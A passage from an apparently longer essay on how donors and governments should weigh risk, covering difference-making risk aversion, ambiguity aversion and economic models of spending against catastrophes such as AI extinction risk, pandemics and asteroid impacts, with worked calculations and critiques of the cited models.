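Duffy corrected the study in November 2023. She had overestimated how many shrimp die before slaughter, and fixing this raised the expected value of stunning from about 30 to 38 healthy years per $1,000. A better estimate of the global burden of malaria made no visible difference. Under the weighted linear model, the value of the long-term conservative project also fell, from between −100 and −1,000 units to about −6,300, and the list of corrections doesn't explain why. The project's rank hardly changed, but a shift of that size is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

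Rethink Priorities lists several limits besides the omission of diminishing returns. The study covers a single donation at one time, so it can't show how repeated or divided giving would change the results. It counts only direct effects, its model of existential risk is simple, and many of its inputs are guesses.

A limit that Duffy mentions in a footnote may matter more for work to prevent extinction. A project might be a necessary part of a series that together averts a catastrophe, even though no single project would be enough. Duffy thinks the right model may need to count such contributions, but they are hard to model and she left them for future research. Much work contributes in this way, including basic research and training specialists, so the study may understate how often a donation makes a difference.

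### A choice that is worse for the world

Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence. They define benevolence as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better. Their mildest example is Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, his help will save 6 people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save 2 people and 1 will die. Someone who wants to make as large a difference as possible should hope that the landslide is severe. But Jon can't choose how bad it is, so this strange wish never affects what he does.

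The wish to avoid making no difference affects choices. In their main example, an agent can take one of two actions before a coin lands. The table uses their numbers, with a small bonus of 2 units for option B.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the world if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the world under A | 20 | 10 |
| Value of the world under B | 10 | 22 |
| Difference she makes with A | 10 | 10 |
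| Difference she makes with B | 0 | 22 |

A leaves the world with an even chance of being worth 10 or 20, and B leaves it with an even chance of being worth 10 or 22. Both options guarantee a world worth at least 10 and give a 50% chance of one worth at least 20, but only B gives any chance of 22, so B stochastically dominates A. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B, however averse to bad outcomes she is.

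Suppose an agent who is averse to risk in the difference she makes must choose between a certain 10 (option A) and an even chance of 0 or 22 (option B). If her utility is the square root of the difference she makes, A is worth 3.16 and B is worth 2.35, so she chooses A. She would keep choosing A until B's larger payoff reached 40, because she has only a half chance of getting it and the square root of 40 is twice the square root of 10. A footnote in the paper implies a limit of 22.5, which doesn't match this calculation. A donor with the 3% threshold would choose A until the larger payoff reached about 25.

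B resembles insurance because it helps when the world is otherwise worse. Someone who considers only the difference she makes ignores this advantage, which preventing extinction also has.

This doesn't show that Evie's gift to the malaria charity is itself a dominated choice, because if humanity survives anyway, the gift makes a good future slightly better and work against extinction wouldn't have. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the rest of the world can change the verdict. If the total value of everything else could vary widely enough, a small certain improvement hardly affects the chance of reaching any given level of value, while a small chance of an enormous improvement may affect it more. He thinks this uncertainty is probably large enough to favour preventing extinction, but that other reasonable estimates would favour the gift.

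### When every donor is cautious

Another argument concerns what happens when several donors share this attitude. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves 2 lives for certain but does harm equivalent to 0.2 lives. The risky project saves either 4 lives or none, with equal probability. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed.

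| | Rio chooses safe | Rio chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Renzo chooses safe** | 3.6 lives | 1.8 or 5.8 lives |
| **Renzo chooses risky** | 1.8 or 5.8 lives | 4 lives |

Suppose both have the 3% threshold. Each values the risky project at 1.61 lives and the safe one at 1.8, whatever the other does, because each considers only the difference he makes himself. So they both choose the safe project and together save the equivalent of 3.6 lives. If they had both chosen the risky one, they would have saved 4 lives for certain, which both agree is better.

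This can't happen to donors who agree about the probabilities and maximise the same expected good. At least one of the combinations of choices open to them has the highest expected good. No donor could improve on it by changing only their own choice, and no other combination can be certain to do better.

Benevolent people can still fail in more ordinary ways. Two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrongly where the other would go. Greaves and colleagues attribute such failures to mistaken beliefs or a lack of communication, whereas Rio and Renzo know everything relevant and fail because of what they want.

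One of their own examples is more awkward for the argument. Two people who care only about how good the world is but differ in how risk averse they are can also end up with a result that is certain to be worse than another they could have reached. Greaves and colleagues suggest either that benevolence requires a particular degree of risk aversion or that their definition should exclude such cases, and they don't claim that the argument is conclusive.

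The example also depends on risks that cancel out, as they nearly do across many independent medical projects. The risks in grants to prevent extinction don't cancel out in this way, so the argument about collective defeat is weaker for those grants.

Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by being averse to risk in the difference they make together. But then it is hard to explain why they should consider only themselves and not all donors, or everyone whose actions affect the result. The larger the group they consider, the closer they come to caring about the state of the world.

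### Meaning and being the cause

Many donors keep their preference after hearing these objections. Greaves and colleagues suspect that these donors really want a more meaningful life. Saving children from malaria is a significant thing to have done, while donors may feel their sacrifice was pointless if it prevented nothing.

They reply that these donors usually want their lives to have meaning *through* benevolence, so satisfying a preference that works against benevolence can't give them the kind of meaning they want. This is a good reply to a donor who says she only wants the world to be better. It is weaker against one who openly wants to have helped someone, and Greaves and colleagues accept that morality may include more than benevolence.

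A defender can add that the attitude isn't always self-centred. People may object when a foundation moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to insects that have a 1% chance of being able to feel anything, even though the money isn't theirs. They also tend to judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who is equally reckless but gets home safely, which suggests they care about what an action causes.

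But giving weight to being the cause has an unattractive consequence. Greaves and colleagues imagine Jacinta and Abdullah passing a pond where a child is drowning. Only one person can attempt the rescue, and Abdullah is better placed, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. If being the cause mattered in itself, she would have some reason to do this, even though it makes the rescue less likely to succeed.

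### Distrust of speculative estimates

Donors often say, more practically, that they avoid long shots because the chance of a grant preventing extinction is largely guesswork and may be overestimated. As with hits-based giving, such doubts justify lowering the estimate, but not penalizing the grant further because it will probably make no difference.

If a donor thinks there is a 90% chance that the case for a project is worthless and the project would achieve nothing, she should divide its expected value by 10. If the project still looks better than bed nets, her distrust gives her no reason to reject it. A donor with the 3% threshold would also divide a one in a million chance by 76, even if she were certain that the probability was correct.

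The same reasoning applies to the claim that people understand the effects of their own actions better than the state of the world. A donor can use her local knowledge to estimate how much good an action does, and then maximise the expected good. Aversion to risk in the difference she makes would help only if it corrected some other mistake, such as a habit of underestimating harm.

### Revised difference-making views

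St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, sympathises with the attitude but rejects the usual version. One of his objections is that it favours inaction. He imagines an action that doesn't change the overall chance of a tornado but may change when one happens. If the donor does nothing, a tornado comes in one half of the possible cases, and if she acts, it comes in the other half. Her action is equally likely to cause a tornado or to prevent one, so if she gives extra weight to doing harm, she should do nothing. Almost any action has unpredictable effects like these, and they may be much larger than the intended effects.

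He also points out that the view can stop her from persuading someone else to be more careful. If another funder is running a project with large possible benefits and harms, ending it might prevent the harms but might also lose the benefits. Compared with leaving the project alone, the lost benefits count as harm she has done.

One of several repairs St Jules proposes is to give less than proportional weight to large harms as well as large benefits. Preventing a tornado and causing one then cancel out, so the donor is free to act. But this doesn't remove the conflict with stochastic dominance. If the donor uses the arctangent function, one of St Jules's examples, and measures the earlier coin example in the same units, she should choose A no matter how large B's payoff on tails is.

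Another repair avoids this by comparing the worst result of acting with the worst result of doing nothing, the second worst with the second worst, and so on, instead of comparing results situation by situation. In the coin example, A improves both the worse result and the better one by 10, while B improves the worse one by 10 and the better one by 12, so B is now the right choice. The drawback is that the donor no longer measures what her action would change in each situation, which was the original point of the view. St Jules adds that this version is sensitive to the welfare of people the donor can't affect, and might favour work for the distant future.

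He also considers views that don't compare each option with doing nothing. On one such view, the donor compares each option with every other. Suppose one option saves a life for certain and the other has a one in a million chance of saving a million. Compared with the long shot, the certain rescue has a tiny chance of leaving the world almost a million lives worse off. A donor who gives large losses extra weight may then prefer the long shot more strongly than a risk-neutral donor would. So the repairs don't give Evie a clear defence, since some keep the problem with dominance and others may imply that she should fund work against extinction after all.

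### Ambiguity aversion

A donor may be willing to accept long odds but dislike not knowing what the odds are. The standard illustration, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, has two urns of 100 balls each. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize, although nothing suggests that either colour is more common in the second.

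Greaves and colleagues explain one way to model this. The person considers a range of probabilities and works out the expected value under the most and least favourable ones:

Value = (1 − α) × highest expected value + α × lowest expected value

If α is 0.5, the worst and best cases count equally, and a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the prize is $100 and the chance of winning with the second urn is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A bet on that urn is then worth 60 − 20α dollars. A bet on the first urn is worth $50, so anyone with an α above 0.5 prefers it.

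As with risk, it matters whether the donor dislikes ambiguity about the difference she makes or about the state of the world. Suppose the chance of extinction is between 5% and 20%, and a programme would remove a hundredth of that risk, or between 0.05 and 0.2 percentage points. A donor with an α of 1 who considers only the difference she makes values the programme as a reduction of 0.05 points. If she considers the state of the world instead, she focuses on the possibility that the risk is 20%, so she values the programme as a reduction of 0.2 points.

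Aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes doesn't lead to the same violations of stochastic dominance, at least on reasonable definitions, but it can still lead to collective defeat. In another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, two people bet on urns like Ellsberg's, one on red and the other on black. Each win saves lives, and a win with the unknown urn saves slightly more. If both bet on the same draw from the unknown urn, one of them is certain to win, so together they face no ambiguity. But each may choose the known urn because her own bet on the unknown urn would be ambiguous, and together they then save fewer people.

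Ambiguity aversion counts most heavily against projects that might backfire. Suppose project R has between a 2 and 4 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and between a 0 and 3 in a million chance of causing one. Project S has between a 1 and 2 in a million chance of preventing one and can't do harm. At the midpoint of each range, both projects lower the net risk by 1.5 in a million.

| α | Project R | Project S |
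|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

Project S keeps most of its value even at the highest level of aversion, while project R is worse than doing nothing when α is above 0.8. Duffy's results show the same pattern. The first two columns below come from the expected-difference-made model, and the last two come from Buchak's theory applied to the state of the world, with and without ambiguity aversion.

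| Project | Own difference, lower ambiguity aversion | Own difference, higher ambiguity aversion | State of the world, no ambiguity aversion | State of the world, higher ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-term | 5,000 | −130,000 | 20,000 | −16,000 |
| Conservative, long-term | 40,000 | 25,000 | 7,900 | 4,000 |
| Risky, near-term | 50 | −1,300 | 200 | −160 |
| Conservative, near-term | 400 | 320 | 80 | 40 |
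| Bed nets | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |

Both conservative projects remain better than bed nets in every column. Strong ambiguity aversion makes the risky projects worse than doing nothing, even for a donor who cares about the state of the world. An ambiguity-averse donor can therefore still fund work to prevent extinction, but she needs good evidence that a project won't make extinction more likely.

*Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck 2024) explains that the chance of backfiring matters less for projects that would reduce the risk by an unusually large amount. In one of its more modest scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good. The project therefore has an 11% chance of lowering the risk and a 9% chance of raising it. If the harm were as large as the benefit, shifting just over one percentage point from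 the chance of lowering the risk to the chance of raising it would make the project harmful on average.

Greaves and colleagues note that estimates for asteroid defence rest on relatively firm evidence, unlike those for nuclear war, engineered pandemics or advanced AI. An ambiguity-averse donor could therefore support asteroid defence but hesitate to fund work on the other three risks, even if she thought they were more dangerous.

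## Public cost-benefit analysis: how much a society should pay

A donor may care mostly about the difference her own gift makes, but a government spends money that belongs to the people it protects. Economists therefore start from what those people would pay to lower their chance of dying. This approach can justify a lot of spending against catastrophes without giving any weight to distant generations. How much it justifies depends heavily on how far the spending reduces the risk.

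### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is a price for small changes in risk, and hardly anyone would accept $10 million for certain death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay.

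An agency that applies this price is risk neutral about lives saved, whether or not governments should be. It would value the long shot in Duffy's example, which saves 12 lives on average, at $120 million and the near-certain rescue at $99 million.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the same price to the danger that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a risk of 1%, although the median AI researcher in a large survey put it at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk is worth:

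1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

American GDP per person is about $85,000, so this is more than a year's income. The sum is large because it protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger is due within two decades, a person can pay $5,000 a year for 20 years, and Jones puts the justified spending at about 5% of GDP a year. That assumes the money removes the whole risk, and if it removed only half, people would be willing to pay half as much.

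Spreading the payments matters because the price is estimated from small risks. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so someone with average consumption could not pay $100,000 out of a single year's consumption, and each further dollar she gave up would hurt more than the last. Suppose a reduction in risk is worth w years of consumption at the small-risk price. With a curvature η of 2, she would give up a share w/(1 + w) of one year's consumption for it. Here w is about 1.8, so she would give up 64%, or $36,000. If she paid over 20 years instead, the same adjustment would lower her payment only slightly, from 8.9% of her consumption each year to 8.2%.

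Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People limited their economic activity, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If Americans gave up that much because of a 0.3% risk, he argues, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile against an AI risk at least as large. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a 0.44% death rate.

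The comparison shows that societies will make large sacrifices to save lives, but it's a poor guide to the right amount. The 0.3% died despite the precautions, so the figure doesn't show how many deaths the lost 4% prevented. Lashkari adds in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that the deaths and the cost of precautions were much clearer in the pandemic than they are for AI. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home also protected themselves first. Governments could reserve vaccines for their own citizens, but no country can keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself.

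### Jones's model

To find the right amount, Jones also needs to know how much risk each dollar removes. In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which humanity either dies out or survives. She should keep spending on safety until the consumption she gives up with the last dollar matters as much to her as the extra chance of survival it buys. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, the best choice satisfies:

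s / (1 − s) = responsiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. With deliberately low guesses of 0.01 for responsiveness and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which implies spending about 1.8% of GDP.

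Responsiveness and risk both change as spending grows, so Jones specifies a curve. If x is total spending, measured in years' worth of GDP, it can be written as:

Risk = R₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^x]

R₀ is the risk without any spending, φ (phi) is the share of it that spending can remove, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of this removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. The curve has the same shape as the one for adding independent safeguards, except that some of the risk always remains. In the baseline, R₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are 0.5. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

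Jones calculates that, under his baseline assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Jones's optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
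| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation of the same size | 29.5 |

Optimal spending depends most on the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove. More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. When spending a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk, optimal spending is lower than in the baseline, because a smaller sum removes most of that risk and spending more would remove little of what is left.

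Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. For scale, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The optimum was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the optimum was zero in only 13% of the simulations.

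### A problem with the optimum

The baseline optimum is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at that value per life.

The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Jones's test for whether any spending is worthwhile multiplies the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (0.5), the number of years (10) and the value of eliminating all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's income). The result is 3, and any result above 1 justifies spending. But spending a year's income brings a benefit worth only 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3 of a year's income. Spending for ten years can't improve that ratio of benefit to cost, because the cost also rises tenfold. The model measures spending as a share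 of ten years' income but counts the value of life as if 180 years of consumption were 180 decades.

If both are in the same units and nothing else changes, optimal spending is zero in the baseline and in every variation in the table except the last. In the last variation, valuing one future generation justifies spending about 2.7% of GDP a year instead of 29.5%. Optimal spending would also be zero in more than three quarters of the simulations.

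This doesn't affect the simple calculation of $100,000 per person, which assumes that spending removes the whole risk. The corrected model can still support large budgets. It supports spending about 8% of GDP a year if the initial risk is 5%, as in some of the survey's median answers, and about 2% if the risk is 1% but spending a year's GDP would eliminate 99% of the removable part. With the correction, the case for spending depends much more on evidence that the risk is high or that spending reduces it effectively.

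In slides from August 2025, Jones ended with a lower figure of a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. At $10 million per life, spending that much is worthwhile if it saves at least 10,000 American lives on average, which means lowering the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 34,000. His baseline curve gives a reduction of only about 1 in 87,000.

Lashkari raises two further difficulties. Many proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so it's hard to treat safety as a separate purchase. The probabilities are also unknown, and an ambiguity-averse society might plan for the worst of the plausible ones. Planning for the highest plausible risk would raise spending, but planning for the lowest plausible effectiveness of safety measures could reduce spending to zero.

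### A programme that costs $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular set of measures is worth its cost, which avoids having to find an optimum. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next century, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% in a decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

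Their programme includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is then:

- Lower risk of death for each American: 0.1 × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points
- Lives saved on average: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500
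- Value at $7 million per life: $1.27 trillion
- Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years: $646 billion

About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth $517 billion to them alone. For this estimate, Shulman and Thornley used the lowest official value of a life and the highest official discount rate. They think a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If they use that reduction and also value a life at $11.8 million with a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

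The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest step. To defend it, they imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. This is an informed guess, though it assumes fairly little. The programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points on their most cautious figures, and at 0.025 percentage points with the higher value of life and lower discount rate.

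At most $10 billion of the programme's money goes to AI, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics, where the evidence is firmer. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic measures to cost. If such pandemics occur about once a century, a reduction of that size would remove only a fifth of the risk.

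Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce risk. Per dollar, their programme lowers an American's risk of death about 17 times as much as the first year of spending in Jones's baseline. This is why their programme can pass a cost-benefit test that his baseline fails when both are measured in the same units. Their estimate covers a relatively cheap set of measures, and further measures could be much less effective.

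Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving distant generations out. A government that treated the non-existence of future people as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not support it for long. Voters could accept a policy limited to what living people would pay, and Shulman and Thornley believe it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. That is plausible if the cheapest measures provide most of the achievable risk reduction, but less so if spending is as ineffective as in Jones's baseline, where valuing even one future generation raises spending from zero to 2.7% of GDP. They would also let governments fund projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, if present citizens were willing to pay for them.

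### What governments pay in practice

Chevalier compares these figures with American spending on defence against asteroids. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier guesses that the agency's work has halved the risk of a devastating impact, which lowers an American's chance of dying in one over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That saves roughly 4,000 American lives on average, for about $3 billion. The government has been paying about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values the years of life remaining after a decade.

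Voters don't seem to object to the spending itself. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. She suggests that people may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough to guard against a very unlikely event. Countries also have an incentive to let others pay, and hardly any outside the United States and Europe contribute. Sharing the cost would make more measures worthwhile. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but could be a good investment for a group of countries.

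People may also not regard extinction as equal to the sum of everyone's deaths. Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from dangers such as car crashes, after which families and countries carry on. Someone who cares about humanity's survival might pay more to prevent an extinction than to prevent the same number of scattered deaths, while someone who cares only about her own survival would pay the same for either. The low spending on asteroids doesn't show which attitude is more common, because misunderstanding and free-riding would also explain it.

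### Curvature and the risk people should accept

The curvature of the utility function also matters when the source of a danger makes people richer. If the value of extra consumption diminishes quickly, a person gains little from faster growth but would still lose everything if she died, so she should accept less risk in exchange for growth.

In a 2024 paper, Jones imagined that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. His later slides give the highest risk people should accept as 33% if η is 1, but 2% or less if η is 2 or 3. If AI also cured diseases and halved death rates, people with an η of 3 should accept a risk of about 25%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

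In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, revised from a 2025 paper), Growiec and Prettner compare growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with growth of 30% a year after one. They define a takeover as AI making society's key decisions, and the AI may turn out to share human goals or may kill everyone immediately. They discount future welfare at 3% a year. If η is 1.5, which they consider realistic, society should accept a takeover only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. A takeover that was certain to cause extinction later would be acceptable only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

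These limits depend on another assumption in the utility formula, the level of consumption at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With η at 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption. Lashkari's slides give a value of about $250,000 for a year of life, or six years of consumption. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with that value.

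| η | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Higher curvature still makes people more cautious, but the steep drop above η = 1 comes largely from the very high value of life in Growiec and Prettner's calculation. They also warn that η represents both how much people want to smooth their consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity should accept, and that these two attitudes may differ.

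They also calculate what society should pay to make the gamble safe. Even with η at 1, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less drastic than it sounds because their income grows by 30% a year, so after about seven years they would be consuming as much as they did at the start.

### Extinction risk and impatience

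Growiec and Prettner found a different effect in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). People who may not live to enjoy a future benefit have a reason to prefer benefits now. Their own mortality matters less if they care about their descendants, who can enjoy the benefit after they die, but extinction would leave no descendants to enjoy it. In a stable population where each generation fully replaces the last, the chance of individual death drops out of the discount rate and only the yearly chance of extinction remains.

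A benefit due in 50 years keeps 95% of its value if the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, but only 61% if the chance is 1% a year. Someone who learns that the danger is greater than she thought therefore has less reason to make any long-term investment, including in research that might take decades to make the world safer. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging extinction risk can weaken the incentive to prevent it.

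They allow one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, since its success would also make the future worth more. This exception is large, because lowering the risk is the purpose of the spending discussed by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley. But the paradox partly remains. If the yearly risk stays constant at M, humanity can expect to survive for 1/M years. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% adds about 11 years to the expected future, while cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500. The same 0.1-point reduction is therefore worth much less when other dangers are likely to end humanity anyway.

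### Losses without a limit

All these calculations multiply the size of a loss by its probability. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the result can be infinite, which he called the dismal theorem. This happens when, as outcomes get worse, their harm grows faster than their probability falls. Weitzman argued that climate change may be like this, because limited past data can't rule out extreme outcomes.

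Suppose consumption has a 1 in 2 chance of falling to half its present level, a 1 in 4 chance of falling to a quarter, a 1 in 8 chance of falling to an eighth, and so on. With η at 2, an extra dollar is worth 4 times as much as today in the first case, 16 times in the second and 64 times in the third. The average value of setting aside a dollar that will arrive in the future is:

½ × 4 + ¼ × 16 + ⅛ × 64 + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …

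This sum is infinite, so society should apparently be willing to give up almost everything today to protect the future. Making each probability a million times smaller doesn't change this, because a millionth of an infinite sum is still infinite. The sum is finite if the probabilities fall faster. For example, if they are 1 in 8, 1 in 64, 1 in 512 and so on, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which equals 1.

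William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay an unlimited amount to remove any chance, however small, of ending up with nothing. But real people accept small risks of death for modest increases in pay, which is why the value of a statistical life is finite.

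Weitzman recognised that a finite value of life would cap the loss, but thought the answer would then depend heavily on where the cap was. In the example, if consumption can't fall below about a thousandth of its present level, the average value of the future dollar is about 2,000. If it can fall to a millionth, the value is about 2 million, although the added outcomes, those below a thousandth, have a combined probability of less than 1 in 1,000. Nordhaus's reply is a good reason to reject unlimited spending, but the answer still depends heavily on the outcomes people know least about.

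### Several catastrophes at once

Even when every loss is finite, a government can go wrong by assessing catastrophes separately, as Martin and Pindyck showed. Their result follows from how the benefits and costs combine. Suppose people would permanently give up a share w of their consumption to be rid of a catastrophe, and preventing it would cost a share τ (tau). For independent catastrophes and η above 1, they convert these shares into a benefit B and a cost K:

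B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should then avert whichever set of catastrophes gives the highest value of:

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

The benefits add up but the costs multiply, because each payment leaves people poorer and makes the next one more painful. Suppose η is 2 and there are two catastrophes. People would give up 20% of their consumption to eliminate either one, and preventing each costs 18%. For each catastrophe, B is then 0.25, and dividing by 1 + K is the same as multiplying by 0.82.

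| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.000 |
| One | 1.25 × 0.82 | 1.025 |
| Both | 1.50 × 0.82 × 0.82 | 1.009 |

Each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society should pay for only one. After costs, averting one catastrophe is as good as a permanent 2.5% rise in consumption, while averting both is as good as a rise of only 0.9%. If each measure cost 15% instead, averting both would be best.

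Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost only about 0.13% of American GDP a year, so a government can safely assess it separately from other measures. A government couldn't safely assess several measures separately if each were on the scale of Jones's 15.8%.

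## How fast returns actually fall

Jones supports a very different budget from Shulman and Thornley, largely because they disagree about how much risk a dollar removes. Funders also need to know how quickly that amount shrinks as a cause gets more money. The curvature η measures this. At an η of 0.375, doubling total spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%, compared with 50% at an η of 1.

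Much of the disagreement between the five views depends on η. With $10 billion already in a cause, for example, a funder who is risk neutral about the good done should prefer a 10% chance of adding $15 billion to a certain $1 billion if η is 0.375 but not if it is 2, and the choice is close at 1. Someone whose caution comes from diminishing returns would make the same choice at each value of η, because the two views share an aim and differ only in how quickly they expect returns to fall. A funder who is risk averse about outcomes gives prevention extra weight whatever η is, but if η is high, the cheap protection runs out early and she should move on to the next risk sooner. A small donor who dislikes making no difference can mostly ignore η, except that a high η in a well-funded cause means her chance of making a difference has already shrunk.

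η determines how far a government should expand a programme that passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose the last dollar of a $1 billion programme brings $4 of benefits. The government should expand the programme to about $40 billion if η is 0.375, but only to $4 billion if η is 1 and to $2 billion if η is 2.

### Global health

The most widely cited estimate comes from Favaloro and Berger (2021), *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework*, written for Open Philanthropy. GiveWell, which researches and recommends global health charities, had projected how much it could spend at different levels of cost-effectiveness. The standard curve fit these projections best with an η of 0.375, though Favaloro and Berger were quite uncertain about the projections. Open Philanthropy expected returns to research and advocacy to fall faster, roughly logarithmically,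 because that work depends more on finding the right people.

GiveWell's recent growth allows a rough check. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives its grants as $418 million in 2025 and expects about $1 billion in 2026. Over the same period GiveWell lowered its funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it still makes a grant, from 8 to 6 times the value of giving cash to very poor households. On the standard curve this implies:

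η = ln(8/6) / ln(1,000/418) ≈ 0.33

That is close to 0.375, but it isn't strong confirmation. If the new money eventually pushes the bar down to 4.5, the same calculation gives 0.66. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) treats 4.5 as equivalent to Coefficient Giving's own new bar. Cuts in government aid had also left good programmes short of money, which would have kept the bar high while spending grew. Funders also set the bar partly by using models like the one behind the 0.375, so the two figures may not be independent.

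Trammell points to a much higher estimate by Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charity. Dickens put η for global health at 1 or more, and perhaps above 3. He compared the best health programmes with cash transfers, using guesses for three quantities: how many times better the programmes are (R), how much money effective programmes have already received (S), and how much more they could absorb before they did no more good than cash (F). The curvature is then:

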